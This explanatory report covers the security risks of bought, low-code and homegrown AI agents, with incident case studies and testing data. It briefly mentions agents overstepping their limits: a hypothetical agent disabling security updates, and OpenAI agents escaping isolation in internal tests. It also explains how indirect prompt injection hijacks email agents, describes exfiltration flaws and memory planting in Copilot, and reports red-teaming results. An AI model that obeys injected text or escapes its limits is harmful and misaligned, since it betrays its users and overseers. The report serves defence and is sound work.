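# Security risks of third-party, low-code and homegrown AI agents

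## The three kinds of agent and who controls each part

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. A chatbot can answer a question about a late invoice, while an agent can also find the invoice in a mailbox, look up the order and make the payment. Organisations get agents in three ways: they buy them from a vendor, assemble them in a low-code tool (a visual or form-based builder that needs little or no programming), or write them in-house. This choice affects who controls what the agent can access and who controls the record of its actions.

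### The parts of an agent

The model is the only new part of an agent. The software around it, which engineers often call a harness, is fairly ordinary. The harness sends the model written instructions, a list of available tools and any material gathered so far during the task. The model returns text. If the text is a request to use a tool, such as a mailbox search, the harness runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness stops it.

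Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write one turn of this cycle as formulas. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$, which might be the text of an email. It updates its memory, $M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$, from the old memory, the new observation, the previous plan $Z_{t-1}$ and the feedback $E_{t-1}$ from the last action. The model, whose trained weights are $\theta$, then produces a plan, $Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t)$, and an action, $A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws from a probability distribution, so the same inbox can lead to different actions on different days. Some agents keep their memory between tasks, so a bad entry can keep affecting their actions long after its source has gone.

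An agent can use a tool only if the system behind it grants access. Often the agent holds a delegated token, a stored credential that lets it act in another system on a user's behalf. The user signs in once and agrees to the access, the other system issues the token, and the agent presents it with each later request, even when the user is away. A mail server can check that the token is valid, but not whether the user wanted a particular message sent. Anyone who steals a copy of the token gets the same access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns against tokens that never change, are shared by several agents, or are poorly protected in storage.

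Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A system's owner sets up one MCP server that lists the available functions, and any agent that follows the standard can call them. In its July 2026 release notes, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The July version of the protocol puts the tool's name in the header of each web request, so a gateway between the agent and the server can block a call without reading the rest of the request.

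Complying with the Model Context Protocol does not by itself make access safe. The current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires a server to check that each token was meant for that server, which stops a token for one service from opening another. But authorisation as a whole is optional, so a developer can leave it out and still comply. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says the safety of such controls depends on how carefully people implement them.

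A guardrail is a check outside the model's judgement that filters an agent's inputs, outputs or actions, such as a rule that a person must approve any payment above a set sum. A trace is a step-by-step record of one run's inputs, tool calls and results, and of the identity used. Without traces, an investigator has little evidence except the agent's own account of what it did.

Least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, means granting only the access that a task needs. A calendar assistant breaks the rule if it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Least privilege limits an agent's reach, meaning the data and systems it could affect if somebody took it over or it went wrong. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. *Agent Security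 is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by Google, Nvidia and university researchers, points out that an agent's job changes with every request, and the right permissions change with it. It is easier to grant enough access for the broadest job anyone can imagine.

### Bought, assembled or written

A third-party agent is one that a vendor builds and runs on its own platform for many customers. A current example is Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft says plans and carries out long tasks across a customer's Microsoft 365 applications and connected systems, with checkpoints where the user approves the work.

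A low-code agent is one that somebody assembles from ready-made parts in a visual or form-based tool. That person, the maker, is often not a programmer. In Microsoft Copilot Studio, a maker writes instructions in plain language, picks connectors to company systems and chooses the event that starts the agent, such as a new email.

A homegrown agent consists of code that an organisation writes and runs itself around a model, which it usually buys from a laboratory. Its developers might use LangGraph, an open-source framework in which they define the permitted steps as a graph and the model makes the decisions within each step.

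Microsoft's *Technology plan for AI agents* advises customers to choose the option that takes the least work: a ready-made agent if one fits, the low-code tool if it meets the requirements, and otherwise custom code. Microsoft recommends the same order in its security advice, reasoning that a customer who buys a finished service has less to design, operate and secure. This is reasonable advice for a company with no engineers to spare, but it comes from the seller, and a customer who leaves the work to a vendor also gives up much of the control.

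*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, includes a diagram of how control over an agent is divided. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI makes the model, writes the surrounding code and can observe the agent in use. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, has less control over its Breeze agents. It runs the orchestration, but the models come from OpenAI, customers do much of the design, and HubSpot may see only part of what happens after launch. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, has direct access to the place where the agent acts. None of the three companies has much control over the outside tools its agent calls.

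The survey's researchers read documentation instead of testing the agents, and they covered only public products that work without software engineering, so the survey has nothing on homegrown agents. Microsoft's shared responsibility model partly fills this gap. It divides an AI service into three layers: the platform (the model and the machines it runs on), the application (the surrounding code, plugins and safety systems) and usage (who may use the service, and with what data). Whoever does the work in a layer is generally responsible for its security. The division below is a rough inference from the two sources, and contracts and settings can shift it.

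| Part | Third-party agent | Low-code agent | Homegrown agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor picks it, and may buy it from a laboratory | Platform supplies it; the maker can sometimes choose from a menu | Organisation picks it; a laboratory usually trains and hosts it |
| Surrounding code | Vendor | Platform runs it; the maker adds instructions and steps | Organisation |
| Permissions | Customer's administrators and users, from the options the vendor offers | Maker, within limits that administrators set | Organisation's developers and administrators |
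| Guardrails | Vendor builds them in; the customer can adjust some | Platform offers them; the maker or an administrator often has to switch them on | Organisation builds or buys them |
| Logs | Vendor holds them and shows the customer a part | Platform holds them; administrators see what it exposes | Organisation, if its developers wrote the logging |
| Off switch | Vendor can halt the service; the customer can revoke access | Platform and administrators, sometimes only for all agents at once | Organisation can stop the code and cancel tokens; the laboratory can withdraw the model |

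Permissions are the only part in which the customer has a meaningful say for all three kinds of agent. Even a company that buys a finished agent and cannot see its code decides which mailboxes and folders to connect. Low-code tools complicate this with a setting called maker credentials, which lets an agent act with its maker's permissions no matter who is using it.

Guardrails vary more, even within one company's products. According to Microsoft's *Visual Framework*, a user always stays in the loop in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In Copilot Studio, actions can run on their own unless someone adds an approval step, and developers using Microsoft's programming kit have to design the safeguards themselves. Responsibility for the same kind of check therefore falls to Microsoft in the first case, the maker in the second and an engineering team in the third, and the maker is the least likely of the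 three to know about it.

Staufer and colleagues call a low-code agent a joint product of the platform and the business user. The platform provider cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model, so each relies on work it cannot check.

### Where the kinds overlap

Some products don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Copilot Studio is a low-code tool that Microsoft runs as a service for many customers, so an agent built in it can be put at risk by its builder's bad settings or by a fault in Microsoft's platform. Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for programmers, also offers agents that need little or no code. Its "hosted" agents run the customer's homegrown code on infrastructure that Microsoft manages.

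The three kinds are an industry convention, and no technical standard defines them. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, counts five, including separate types for coding agents on employees' own devices and for fine-tuned models. It says most large enterprises run all five, though it has a product for each type and so has an interest in there being many.

Most homegrown agents contain a large bought part, the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use or on trial. Of these, 17 relied on closed-source models, mainly the strongest ones from the big laboratories. The teams that used open models had specific reasons, such as the cost of very heavy use or rules against sharing sensitive data. The paper also found that 70% of deployed agents ran on off-the-shelf models that the teams had prompted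 but not retrained. The sample drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks and dates from April to November 2025, so the figures are a rough guide.

Some of those 20 teams worked at startups whose business is agents. The same agent can be homegrown for the company that wrote it and third-party for that company's customers, because the labels describe an organisation's relation to an agent.

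### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as instructions. It is indirect when the text sits in an email, web page or file, so the attacker doesn't need access to the agent.

The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that handles email. A stranger sends it a message containing hidden instructions. During the agent's normal work, the surrounding code passes the message to the model along with everything else. The model treats the stranger's instructions as part of its task and outputs a request for a tool call. The code makes the call with the owner's permissions, collecting sensitive messages and forwarding them to the attacker. The attack involves no stolen password, and the token is valid throughout.

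Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why the same fix does not work for language models. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one, without separating instructions from data. In the notation above, the stranger's email arrives as part of $O_t$ and then enters the memory, the plan and the action, and none of the formulas has a term for who wrote it.

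Developers try to teach models the difference by marking outside text as data, or by training the model to rank its developer's instructions above anything it finds in a document. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack. David C thinks they impose a distinction on a technology that has none, and that a complete fix may never come. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes a little further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model, though a new kind of model could refute this.

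The evidence so far supports it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate as the number of attempts grew.

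Newer models have since replaced both models, and the rates do not apply to ordinary use. The contestants could see the conversation before they wrote their attack, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know much less, but they can also try again, and at a 0.5% success rate, an attack succeeds on average once every 200 attempts.

The competition did not compare bought, low-code and homegrown agents, but all three are probably vulnerable because the weakness is in the model and they use much the same models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the products in their survey depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which most homegrown teams also use. How an organisation got its agent affects what an injected instruction can reach and who can limit the damage.

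David C relays a simple rule that while a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an agent reading mail from strangers would have no access to privileged tools. The Frontier Model Forum discusses a related test, which is whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of these is much harder to use for stealing data. Both rules make agents less useful, since an email assistant, for example, might not be able to send email.

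### Attacks, bad settings, bugs and agents' own mistakes

Agents also do damage without an attacker, though prompt injection gets most of the attention. Reports of "agent incidents" tend to mix four different things.

In an attack, somebody deliberately makes the agent act against its owner's interests. In a misconfiguration, the software works as its developers intended, but somebody has chosen a setting that allows too much access, as with the calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings. A software flaw is a mistake in the code of the agent, its platform or one of its tools. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had wrongly exempted one such command. An agent's own unintended action requires neither an attacker nor a bug. The Australian Signals Directorate gives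 the hypothetical example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible that switches off security updates because they cause restarts. In a real case cited in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, OpenAI's agents got around their isolation during internal tests with reduced safeguards and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

One incident can involve several of the four. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems and never reviews that decision. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. An analyst could correctly classify this incident as either an attack or a misconfiguration, which is a reason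 for caution about statistics on the causes of agent incidents.

Some controls work whatever the cause of the failure. For example, a check outside the model that blocks an agent from sending files to unknown addresses will stop both a hijacked agent and a mistaken one. Fixing the underlying problem, however, depends on who controls the faulty part. A customer can quickly correct its own bad setting, and a company can patch a bug in its homegrown code. If the bug is in a vendor's agent, the customer can cut off the agent's access while waiting for the vendor to fix it.

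## How one flaw at a vendor reaches many customers

A bug in a homegrown agent usually harms one organisation, but a vendor may have hundreds of customers on the same agent, so one fault at the vendor can harm many of them in the same week. A shared component whose failure harms many organisations at once is a concentrated failure point. A third-party agent has at least three: the model, the vendor's platform code, and the vendor's store of delegated tokens.

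A weakness in a model exists in every product that uses the model, and a flaw in platform code exists in every customer's version of the service, but an attacker still has to reach each victim separately. An attacker who instead copies the token store gets working credentials for many customers' systems at once.

### The model

Most agents run on one of three model families, so a company that changes vendors or writes its own agent may still depend on the same model.

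The main weakness these products share is prompt injection. When a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot became public in June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that much the same attack had already appeared in a dozen products. Switching to another lab's model makes a successful attack less likely but does not remove the weakness.

In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks on the model that did best worked 0.5% of the time. That rate is an average over thousands of different attempts, most of them useless. An attacker can buy access to the same model, test messages in private and send only one that works. If the attacker emailed that message to 700 companies whose agents use the same model and the same surrounding code, it would probably succeed at far more than the three or four companies that a 0.5% rate implies.

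The laboratory's decisions spread in the same way. A new version of a model changes the behaviour of every agent that uses it, for better or worse, and if the laboratory's service goes down, those agents all stop at once. An outage is expensive, but it does not give anyone access to customers' mailboxes, because the access tokens are in the vendor's software around the model.

### The platform code: four flaws in Copilot

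Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a user's work emails, chats and files. All its customers depend on code that Microsoft runs, so a flaw in that code exposes them all until Microsoft fixes it. Since early 2025, outside researchers have found several flaws that would have let a stranger steal data through Copilot.

The forerunner was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that could expose data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Itay Ravia's team at Aim Labs, a security research group, found it. An attacker only had to send an email. Copilot processed it automatically, so the recipient did not have to open it or click on anything (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and published its findings in June, after it was fixed. Microsoft made the fix on its own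 servers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent*. Ravia warned that other chatbots and agents might have the same kind of flaw.

A year later, a flaw called SearchLeak appeared in the enterprise version of Copilot. Varonis, the data-security company that found it, reports in *SearchLeak* (2026) that the attack needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. It could expose almost anything the victim had access to, including emails, meeting notes, and files on salaries or planned acquisitions. Emails often contain one-time login codes, so an attacker could then have taken over other accounts. The Next Web reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Microsoft fixed it on its servers, and ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, knew of no real attacks when it published *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could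 Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*.

Varonis disclosed CoSnitch in August 2026. Unlike the other flaws, it affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product, as a United Nations University article also notes. It still matters to employers because staff can connect work accounts to consumer tools. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), one click could expose a connected Gmail account, Google Drive, calendar or OneDrive, as well as past chats with Copilot. The researchers also planted instructions in Copilot's permanent memory, where they survived a password change. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026, and Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited it. Even so, an instruction planted before the patch could stay in memory until somebody deleted it.

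On 3 December 2026, Vitaly Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) disclosed three more ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. A message that nobody had opened could again expose work emails, chats and files. Microsoft's documentation describes a block on outgoing traffic from the isolated area where code runs, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Cato AI Labs, where Simonovich works, knows of no attacks on real customers.

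The Cato team that found ReLeak had also found EchoLeak a year earlier. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made" since then. Cato sells AI security products and so benefits from this claim, but the sequence of flaws supports it.

SearchLeak helps explain why new flaws keep appearing. It combined a form of prompt injection with two long-known kinds of web bug, and Varonis says the attack needed all three. Microsoft can therefore stop this sort of attack by fixing ordinary code. But the model still follows instructions in text it should only read, and researchers keep looking for other ways to get the data out.

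No attacks are known, but a victim could easily have missed one. Varonis says that the outgoing traffic in CoSnitch looked just like Copilot's normal traffic, and that planting a memory left no log entry that security tools would flag.

These flaws exposed every customer, but they would not have harmed every customer equally. An attacker had to get an email or a link to each target, and Copilot could retrieve only what that user had permission to see. A company that let all its staff open the salary files therefore stood to lose more than one that restricted them.

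### The token store: Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of their clients and deals. The connections used delegated tokens issued under OAuth, a widely used standard for such credentials, and Salesloft stored the tokens in its cloud account.

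Anyone who controlled Salesloft's cloud account could also get into Drift customers' Salesforce records. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), a case study by the security company SpecterOps, says most of those customers probably saw Drift as just another approved Salesforce app.

In 2025 an attacker stole tokens belonging to Drift's customers. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated. Between March and June, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems, then got into Drift's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and took the tokens.

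When Salesloft first published this account, CyberScoop pointed out that the company had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub, or from there into the cloud. Mandiant's final summary partly explains the second step, saying that the attacker searched for stored secrets and copied them out along with code. That fits the SpecterOps analysis, in which Salesloft kept the credentials for its cloud systems in GitHub, so access to GitHub could give an attacker access to the cloud. How the attacker first got into GitHub is still unexplained.

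Google's investigators say the thefts from customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems by running queries on support cases, client accounts, users and sales opportunities. The attacker then searched this data for passwords and for keys to other services, including AWS, which the investigators think was the main purpose. If a customer had pasted a password into a support ticket, the attacker could therefore get into a system that had never been connected to Drift.

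The attacker also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, which hold a company's mail and files. This was an ordinary theft of credentials from a company that sells an AI agent. The attacker did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform or break into Google. The attack did not involve prompt injection either, so better defences inside the model would have made no difference.

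Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News later reported, in September, that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The true number of victims is probably between these figures, since companies have reasons not to come forward.

The damage depended partly on what each customer had connected. The security company Sophos used Drift without linking it to Salesforce, and said this had greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data (Sophos, 2025). Secureworks, which the same notice covers, had shut down its Drift account in April. Google's first advisory, on 26 August, repeated Salesloft's view that the campaign had not affected customers without a Salesforce connection. But two days later, after finding the email thefts, Google told all Drift customers to treat every connected token as compromised.

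Even customers who lost no data were left without Drift for a time. Salesloft took it offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, when many of its connections still had to be restored. Salesforce had also cut its link to Salesloft's main sales platform as a precaution, although investigators found no evidence of data theft there.

### Context.ai and Vercel

Vendors also use other vendors. In the first half of 2026, Salesloft told customers that it was adding three outside suppliers to its services, which include Drift. Customers can at least read such a list, but in another incident that year, the organisation at risk did not know it had a vendor.

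In June 2025, Context.ai released a consumer office suite in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. With a user's permission, the agents could also use tokens to act in the user's other applications. In March 2026, the company found an intruder in its cloud systems. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the break-in to password-stealing software that infected Context.ai around February.

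At least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, signed up for Context.ai's suite with a work account and chose "Allow All" when it asked for permissions. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says Vercel's settings appear to have let this choice grant broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so a review of its contracts would not have turned up the connection.

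The attacker used a stolen token to get into the employee's Google account. According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then got into the employee's Vercel account and, from there, Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker read environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Environment variables are settings stored alongside an application, and they often include passwords and keys for other services. When a customer marks a variable as sensitive, Vercel prevents anyone from reading it back later.

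By this point the damage had spread from Context.ai to Vercel to Vercel's customers, and a stolen key could take it to a fourth group of organisations. Vercel says the breach affected a "limited subset" of customers and, after a wider search, a small number of additional accounts, but it has not published a total. It also says the compromise at Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. Vercel publishes software packages that other developers build into their own products, and tampering with those could have spread the harm much further. Vercel examined the packages with GitHub, Microsoft and others and found no sign of tampering. It closed the incident on 16 October.

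Vercel's bulletin begins with the compromise of Context.ai, while Context.ai emphasizes the "Allow All" permission and Vercel's settings. Both explanations are self-interested but probably correct, because the theft required Context.ai to lose its tokens and one of those tokens to grant far too much access.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Take 700 customers, about the number that Google thought the Drift thefts might have affected, and suppose that each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year. (The percentages here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.) Let $X_i$ equal 1 if customer $i$ has a breach and 0 if not. The expected number of breaches is

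$$E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{700} X_i\right] = 700 \times 0.01 = 7.$$

Expected values add the same way whether or not the events are connected. The expected value is therefore 7 whether each customer runs its own separate system or all of them depend on one vendor whose failure would hit everyone.

The two cases differ in how much the total varies from year to year. If the risks are independent, the variance is $700 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 6.93$, and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 2.6. Most years have between 4 and 10 breaches, and the chance of 20 or more in one year is below 1 in 20,000. If all the customers fail together, 99 years in 100 have no breaches and the other has 700. The variance is $700^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 4851$, and the standard deviation is about 70.

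Now suppose the vendor is better at security than its customers and has only a 0.2% chance of a breach each year.

| Arrangement | One customer's yearly risk | Expected breaches | Standard deviation | Chance of no breaches | Chance that all 700 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 separate systems | 1% | 7 | 2.6 | 0.09% | Practically zero |
| One vendor, no better than its customers | 1% | 7 | 70 | 99% | 1% |
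| One vendor, five times safer | 0.2% | 1.4 | 31 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A single customer is better off with the safer vendor, which cuts its risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. Whether the same failure also affects 699 other companies makes little difference to that customer's own losses. But an insurer that covers all 700 would face a 0.2% chance each year of having to pay 700 claims at once, which would practically never happen if the companies used separate systems. An economy with 500 such vendors would average one mass failure a year.

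Real cases fall between these extremes. If every pair of customers has the same correlation $\rho$, where 0 means that their breaches are unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together, the variance for $n$ customers with breach chance $p$ is

$$\mathrm{Var} = n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

When a rare failure at the vendor is the only source of breaches, $\rho$ is roughly the share of customers harmed each time the vendor fails. Bad years become much worse even when that share is small. The 22 confirmed victims of the Drift thefts were about 3% of the 700 organisations potentially affected. Even if the true share was that low, setting $\rho = 0.03$ and keeping each customer's risk at 1% gives a standard deviation of about 12, more than four times the figure for separate systems. At $\rho = 0.1$, it is 22.

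The individual customer's gain is less certain than the table suggests, because the risks from several vendors add up. Five vendors with a 0.2% risk each give a total risk of almost exactly 1%. The customer is still much safer if each one replaces a system that the customer would otherwise have run at a 1% risk. But agents are easy to sign up for, and an agent can add a new connection and its risk without replacing anything, as the Vercel employee's office suite did.

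A vendor's risk also depends on its size. A store of 700 companies' tokens is worth far more effort to a thief than any one company's, so the vendor must defend itself better than those companies would, by enough to make up for the extra attacks.

### Does it help to leave security to the vendor?

The argument for centralisation is that a large vendor can afford specialists most of its customers could not hire, and can fix a flaw once for everyone.

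The Copilot flaws support the argument that a vendor can repair a flaw for all its customers at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and SearchLeak on its own servers, and it closed all three ReLeak routes before they became public. With software that customers host themselves, including some low-code agent builders, each administrator has to install the update, and some take months or never do it. Outside researchers also examine Copilot repeatedly because so many companies use it, while researchers such as Varonis might never examine a homegrown agent with the same weakness.

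A vendor can deliver a patch to all its customers in a day, but writing the patch can take most of a year. Microsoft took more than eight months to patch CoSnitch, a flaw that users could not fix themselves. Varonis published the details only on the day of the patch. Waiting was reasonable because an earlier announcement would also have alerted attackers, but it meant users had no reason to disconnect anything until the patch arrived.

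Central control also helped Salesloft respond to the thefts. It changed the keys it managed centrally, which cancelled every affected OAuth token without any action by customers. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys, which are fixed passwords for software, had to cancel those keys themselves in each outside service. But Salesloft and Salesforce did not revoke the tokens until 20 August, after at least eleven days of theft. Any password the attacker had found in the stolen records kept working until its owner changed it.

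The argument about expert staff is weaker. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account for months. Context.ai detected its own intrusion and hired CrowdStrike, a leading investigation firm, but told only one customer at the time. A month later, with the help of information from Vercel, it learned that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. Neither company has Microsoft's resources, and Vercel's bulletin traces its own incident to a "small" AI tool. The case for centralisation depends on vendors being large and competent, but many companies that sell agents are young and ask for the same permissions.

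Scale does help with detection. A single Drift customer would have seen some odd queries from an app it had already approved. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft could compare activity across many customers, and together they notified the affected organisations.

These incidents don't show how often comparable homegrown agents fail, and a breach at one company gets far less attention than one that may involve 700. On this evidence, central control is an advantage when the flaw is in platform code, but a much weaker defence for stored tokens, because the thief can finish before the vendor notices.

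Customers can sometimes run a vendor's software in their own environment, so the vendor doesn't store their tokens with those of other customers. Context.ai's product for businesses works this way, and the company says the incident did not affect it. Customers then have to do more of the work themselves, which many buyers were paying to avoid.

Otherwise, the choice depends on whether the vendor's yearly risk is nearer 0.2% or 2%, and customers can rarely tell. In the spring of 2025, a company using Drift could have checked its own Salesforce settings carefully and found nothing wrong, even though an attacker was already reading Salesloft's code.

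## What outside testing of vendor agents shows and misses

A company that buys an agent usually cannot read the vendor's code, see how the vendor stores tokens, or find out how the agent handles a hostile email, so it has to rely on someone who has checked. Vendors test their own products but choose which results to publish. A careful buyer therefore asks for third-party evaluation, meaning testing by someone other than the agent's developer.

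Evaluators are seldom complete outsiders, since the vendor often chooses the firm, pays it and agrees on what it may access. They also do very different jobs. A vendor's security page may list an audit report, a penetration test and a safety evaluation together, even if none of them involved sending the agent a malicious instruction.

### Certificates, penetration tests and agent tests

Business customers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. The accountant might check that departing employees lose their access. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company against it, an auditor checks that the company has made people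 responsible for AI risks, assesses those risks regularly and acts on the results.

Neither standard requires the auditor to attack the agent, so a vendor could pass both audits and still sell an agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email. Audits are more useful against thefts like the one at Drift, because SOC 2 auditors typically review access to code repositories and cloud accounts if the vendor has put them in scope.

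In a penetration test, the vendor hires specialists to break into its systems within agreed limits. They look mainly for ordinary flaws, such as a login page they can bypass or a way for one customer to open another's records. Whether they also try prompt injection depends on the agreement. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's Breeze agents went through a penetration test, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results, so buyers can't tell what the test covered.

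Researchers can test the model alone or the whole agent. To test the model, they give it prompts and simulated tools and score what it does, which lets them compare twenty models under the same conditions. A test of the whole agent includes the vendor's instructions, tools, permissions and guardrails.

| Check | What the evaluator examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit (SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001) | The vendor's procedures and whether staff follow them | How the agent responds to an attack |
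| Penetration test | Whether a skilled intruder can get into the systems in scope | Prompt injection, unless the agreement includes it |
| Model test | How the model behaves in the evaluator's own test software | The vendor's tools, permissions and guardrails |
| Whole-agent test | How the finished product behaves on chosen tasks | Weaknesses in the vendor's other systems, and tasks nobody tried |

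The difference between the last two can be very large. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a test of eleven models in Reflection's own harness. In each attacked run, the testers hid a message in the output of a tool, such as the body of an email. The message was written as if it came from the user and asked for something harmful, such as forwarding a security code. Against the model Inkling 1T, the attack worked in 43.4% of 949 runs. Reflection then added a short policy to the harness's instructions, telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data, and the rate fell to 1.1%. For another model, GPT-OSS-120B, it fell from 32.5% to 5.2%.

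The models had not changed. A buyer who knew only the first figure for Inkling 1T would have overestimated the risk from an agent with the added policy by a factor of about forty, and a buyer could as easily underestimate the risk. However, the low figures come from tests with one fixed message, and Reflection notes in its report that an attacker could adapt the message to get around the policy.

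### What vendors publish

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by Staufer and colleagues, counts what vendors disclose about 30 agents. For each agent, the researchers tried to fill in 45 fields, from the release date to the emergency stop, using public information and corrections from the companies. Eight of the fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries were empty. Business platforms had the highest share missing, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

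The researchers found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They found no information for 23, and the other four fall into neither group. Only five of the 30 had no documented compliance standard. Certificates are thus much easier to find than tests, and a buyer who mistakes a certificate for a test will overestimate how well the agent's security has been shown.

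ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use were the four products with their own system card, a published account of a system's abilities, risks and test results. All four come from companies that make their own models. Vendors that build on someone else's model can point to the model developer's system card instead, but that card doesn't cover the tools they have added. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators may be falsely reassured by such documents.

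A vendor may have tested its agent without publishing the results. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found nothing public, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. Vendors often share audit reports only under a confidentiality agreement, and some may do the same with agent tests. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% replied, and just four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The low response is weak evidence that some of the tests don't exist, since a vendor with a good result has an obvious reason to mention it. A buyer can still learn something by asking for the full report, even if the vendor refuses.

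The index describes the situation on 31 December 2025. Outsiders have published many more results since then, but mostly about models.

### Red-teaming competitions

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long public red-teaming contest, sponsored by several laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios that used simulated tools, trying, for example, to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records.

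*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that contestants made about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Indirect prompt injection worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. An agent that reads outside email is exposed to indirect prompt injection.

The organisers collected 4,700 of the successful attacks into a fixed benchmark. In 2025, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. TechFeed, citing an Anthropic system card, reports that by August 2026 Claude models could resist almost all of the attacks and a newer benchmark had replaced this one.

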